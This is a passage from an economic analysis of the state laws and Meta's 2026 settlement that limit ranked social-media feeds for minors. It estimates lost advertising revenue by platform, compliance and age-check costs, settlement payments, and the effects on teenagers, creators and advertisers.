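The table may understate the loss because the $11 billion is four years old, and Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 alone. The 2020 experiment also measured time on the whole app, so multiplying by 83% may understate the loss by about a sixth. On the other hand, the table may overstate the loss because it includes children under 13, most of whom aren't supposed to have accounts, and assumes that platforms identify every minor. It also ignores parental consent, though that may matter little. Evergreen Economics,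 following New York's analysis, assumes that a third of teenagers will ask for consent and that a quarter of the parents they ask will start the process, so at most about 8% would get their ranked feed back.

Time limits could cost platforms more than the loss of ranking. By the consultancy's figures, a Californian minor spends 795 hours a year on ranked feeds and 199 hours on unranked parts of the apps. If the child spent as much time on the apps without ranking, revenue would fall by 17%. If a parent agreed to the ranked feed but kept SB 976's default limit of an hour a day, ranked time would fall to 365 hours at most, and revenue would fall by about 45% unless the child spent the lost hours on unranked parts of the apps.

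### Why TikTok has more to lose than Facebook

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Bloomberg in August 2026 that Facebook would still work without algorithmic feeds, because people could go back to posts from friends and trusted news sources. He said TikTok would not, because its product is the ranking. PPC Land (2026) pointed out that he gave no figures. He was also discussing a rule for users of all ages. The new state laws would let TikTok keep its ranked feed for adults, so they threaten only part of its business.

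The Harvard estimates give the size of that part. The table applies the formula to each platform's US advertising revenue, assuming the same revenue per hour.

| Platform | Share of US advertising revenue from under-18s, 2022 | Revenue lost if minors' time falls by 11% | Revenue lost if it falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 41% | 3.8% | 17% |
| TikTok | 35% | 3.2% | 15% |
| YouTube | 27% | 2.5% | 11% |
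| Instagram | 16% | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| Twitter (now X) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

TikTok probably belongs near the last column, because a teenager who follows few accounts would have little left to watch. The 21% fall measured on Facebook would cost it about 0.3% of its US advertising revenue. On these assumptions, TikTok's proportional loss would be more than forty times Facebook's.

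Snapchat's figures are probably too high, because people use it mainly for messaging, which a feed rule wouldn't affect. YouTube's figures depend on how the rule affects younger children, who account for about 44% of its revenue from minors. Many of them watch without their own account, so YouTube may never classify them as minors.

Even the high estimate of Meta's loss is modest. If Instagram earned $4.8 billion from US minors and their time fell by half, Meta would lose $2 billion a year, or 1% of its 2025 revenue. Meta's own 1% figure implies a loss of at most $0.8 billion, even if every country adopted the rule.

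The loss to any one platform also depends on whether its rivals face the same rule. Meta (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", and the 2020 experiment supports this. If the rule covered every platform, some of the time lost by one would move to another, so the industry would lose less than the sum of what each platform would lose if restricted alone. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, argues that if the new limits reduce Meta's profits, Meta has a clear financial reason to want them imposed on its competitors too.

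### Software, age checks and audits

Compliance costs seem small compared with advertising losses. Evergreen Economics estimates that California's regulations will cost about 200 companies a total of $5.7 million in the first year. Age checks account for $3.1 million, parental consent for $1.5 million, and documents such as a published explanation of the age checks for $1.1 million. The total is less than 0.5% of what these companies already spend each year on regulatory compliance.

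That figure excludes the cost of most of what the law requires. California's procedure counts only the costs that the regulations add to those of the statute, so the estimate leaves out lost advertising revenue and the work of building new feeds. The consultancy says it cannot yet estimate the cost of the one-hour default or of separately tracking time on ranked and unranked feeds.

The estimate for age checks is low because another California law, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require phone operating systems and app stores to send apps a signal of the user's age. Evergreen Economics assumes that only two platforms will not receive the signal and that it will conflict with a platform's other information 18% of the time. Even if the signal failed completely, checking all 104 million accounts in the state would cost about $16.5 million, or 16 cents per account, at the consultancy's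 rate of $82,707 per company.

New York's official estimates, which the California analysis also uses, are 5 to 15 cents per user for a face scan, 8 to 15 cents for a document check and $6.25 for an appeal. Few users appeal, but appeals make up 40% of the estimated cost per company in California. A face scan that wrongly rejects many young adults is therefore expensive for the platform, because they can appeal. Utah's estimate for a similar law is 5 to 45 cents per attempt.

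No official estimate covers the engineering cost. Several platforms already run a chronological feed, so making it the default for minors should be cheap. Building a good non-personalised feed for a video app would take more work. Social media and streaming companies in California paid their workers an average of $497,276 in 2024, so a team of 100 would cost about $50 million a year in pay, or about 0.02% of Meta's revenue.

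Meta also pays for its settlement's auditor, though it can challenge costs it considers excessive. Neither side has published a budget. If the audit cost $13 million a year, the average that a large American company spends on its financial audit, five years would come to $65 million.

Fixed costs are highest per user for small services. In the California estimates, each company, whatever its size, pays about $12,600 in the first year for notices, published explanations and a plan to deal with cheating. That is 63 cents per user for a service with 20,000 users and less than a tenth of a cent for one with 20 million. New York's certification and record-keeping rules add further costs, and NetChoice calls them a standing burden that "lands hardest on smaller services". The objection is reasonable, although a vendor that sells the same certified check to many services can spread the cost of testing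 it. When the New York State Senate passed the act, it also envisaged a flexible standard for age checks that would take account of a company's size, finances and technical ability.

A small service can avoid most of these costs by not personalising its feed. Pixelfed, a photo-sharing network without advertisements, uses a chronological feed by default, and New York does not require age checks for chronological feeds. This is harder for a new video app competing with TikTok, because a good recommender system may be the only way to attract TikTok's users. The rules could therefore reduce TikTok's revenue but also protect it from new rivals.

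### Meta's settlement as the price of not changing

Meta puts the cost of its August settlement with the states at approximately $18 billion over ten years. The settlement's exhibits give lower totals, according to PPC Land:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Fund for the states' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Separate claims over Facebook data shared with outsiders | $0.46 billion |
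| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten conditional instalments | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

Texas may account for part of the difference, because Meta counts it among the participating states and the exhibits do not.

A state receives the conditional money only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits and the most profitable of them face comparable payments. This gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue those companies. A state that later gives one of them easier terms must also ease Meta's, which discourages leniency.

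Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that operating income was $12.99 billion and would have been about $22.88 billion without the charge. The charge is smaller than the guaranteed total, probably because payments due years from now are worth less today. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 2.9% in after-hours trading when it published the results. Investors seemed untroubled, although strong advertising sales would have helped the share price.

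The guaranteed instalments come to $1.17 billion a year. By the Harvard estimate, removing ranking for every US minor on Instagram would cost Meta $0.4 billion a year if they spent 11% less time there, and $0.8 billion if they spent 21% less. On those figures, Meta would have been better off financially if it had changed its feeds years ago, provided that would have kept it out of court.

The states also accused Meta of misleading the public and of collecting data from children under 13, so a chronological feed would not have ended the case. The settlement gives teenagers the option of a feed without ranking but does not make Meta remove ranking. Meta is paying to resolve claims about its past conduct, and most of its advertising in ranked feeds continues.

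Meta left its other financial forecasts for 2026 unchanged when it announced the deal. This is weak evidence of what the new limits will cost, because most of them are not due until late February 2027.

Other cases could add to the cost. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties in March, and a judge ordered a further $567 million in August. In Los Angeles, a jury awarded one young woman $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. Meta is challenging all of these. Rossini notes that thousands of similar individual claims are pending, and if 1,000 of them won the same amount, Meta would owe $4.2 billion. More than 1,500 school districts have joined a separate federal case.

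### What teenagers would lose and gain

The clearest loss for teenagers is discovery. When a girl with an undiagnosed illness lingers over a video about joint pain, a ranked feed might show her another teenager who describes the same symptoms and gives her a name for them. If her feed showed only accounts she follows, she would need to know the name already to find the same people by searching. The loss therefore falls mainly on children who do not yet know what to look for.

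Removing ranking can also make it harder for children to find communities. A boy who is the only chess player in his village, or the only gay pupil he knows of in his school, can't find others like him by following classmates. New York lets a parent restore the ranked feed, but the boy must first ask for it and agree that the platform may contact his parent. Crowell & Moring add that the parent has to pass an age check, and that the platform need not reveal what the child searches for or likes. That protects his privacy, but doesn't help if his parents refuse or he is afraid to ask.

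Nobody has measured how often ranked feeds lead teenagers to such people, or how many would find them anyway through search, topic pages and friends. Ranked feeds also introduce children to extreme dieting and misogyny, and the platform does not know in advance which kind of discovery a recommendation will lead to. The loss from removing ranking is therefore real but cannot be quantified, and a well-designed popularity chart or topic page would reduce it.

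Removing engagement-based ranking would limit what safety systems can do. Under the settlement, Meta must interrupt repeated exposure to posts that are harmless one at a time but may do harm in quantity, such as those about weight loss or muscular bodies. If a girl follows thirty fitness accounts, a chronological feed shows her every post. Meta's right to moderate the non-personalised feed may not let it break up a run of lawful fitness videos. Adults on Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 saw more content from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil posts, so the net effect on what teenagers see could be good or bad.

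In return, teenagers would spend less time on the platforms. Evergreen Economics estimates that Californian minors who use the six platforms spend an average of 2.7 hours a day on them. If their use fell by as much as adults' did in the 2020 experiment, they would save 18 to 34 minutes a day, or about 110 to 210 hours a year. Some of that time would go to other apps. The rest would be a benefit only if they didn't want to spend it scrolling, and adults' self-control problems suggest that many would be glad to have part of it back.

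The consultancy also tried to value the benefits of SB 976 in money. It arrived at $56 a year per minor for better mental health, $183 for sleep and $390 for attention in class. These numbers are much weaker than they look:

- For mental health, it took the benefit that a study had calculated for universal treatment of 16- to 25-year-olds and assumed that feed restrictions would achieve 5% of it. The 5% is a judgment, not a measurement.
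- For sleep, it assumed 24 extra minutes a night, the midpoint between two experiments on students. One restricted phones before bedtime and the other limited social media to an hour a day, so neither tested ranking.
- For school, it assumed that pupils would recover seven minutes of teaching a day and valued each minute at what the state spends on it, although California already requires schools to restrict phones.

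Only the $56 estimate mainly concerns the feed. At $56 a year for each of 5.9 million minors, the total would be about $330 million a year, more than the $120 million to $220 million that platforms might lose in the state. If the assumed 5% were 2% instead, the total would fall to about $130 million, within the range of those possible losses, so the comparison cannot settle whether the rule is worth its cost.

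### Creators and advertisers

There is little evidence on how the change would affect creators. Instagram's head says creators would find it harder to reach an audience. This is very likely true for newcomers, because an account with no followers depends on recommendations. Suppose a creator gets 30% of her views from minors, and nine in ten of those views come through recommendations. If ranked feeds for minors disappeared and nothing replaced them, she would lose 27% of her views. TikTok already keeps videos made by under-16s out of its recommendations, so its youngest creators would lose few views.

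Posts in X's ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as posts in its chronological feed, which suggests that ranking concentrates attention on posts that are already popular. Without ranking, established creators with small but loyal followings might reach more of their followers, while the most popular creators would reach fewer people who don't follow them.

The settlement's other terms also affect marketing. Teenagers will no longer see like counts by default, so a brand that pays an influencer can't rely on visible popularity to impress them. The ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery removes a common tool of beauty campaigns. PPC Land adds that a national campaign aimed at teenagers now has to deal with at least three sets of rules, since New Mexico has its own court order and some states have not joined the settlement.

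The effect on small advertisers depends on whether platforms may still use a child's data to select advertisements, which the feed rules leave partly open. Platforms choose advertisements through auctions that use data about the user. The American laws cover posts that users make or share, so a platform could argue that it may still use this data for advertisements, even in a chronological feed. A drama school in Buffalo would then reach fewer teenagers, but still the ones most likely to enrol. Without the data, the school would have to pay to reach many people with no interest in acting.

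Either way, if teenagers watch less, there will be fewer ad slots, and the auctions would probably push up the price of those that remain. A large brand can move its budget to television, games or streaming. A small firm that has learned to sell through one app has fewer alternatives, although it can still pay creators whom local teenagers follow. When advertisers move their money, other companies gain income that the platforms lose, so the billions in the earlier table overstate the cost to the whole economy.
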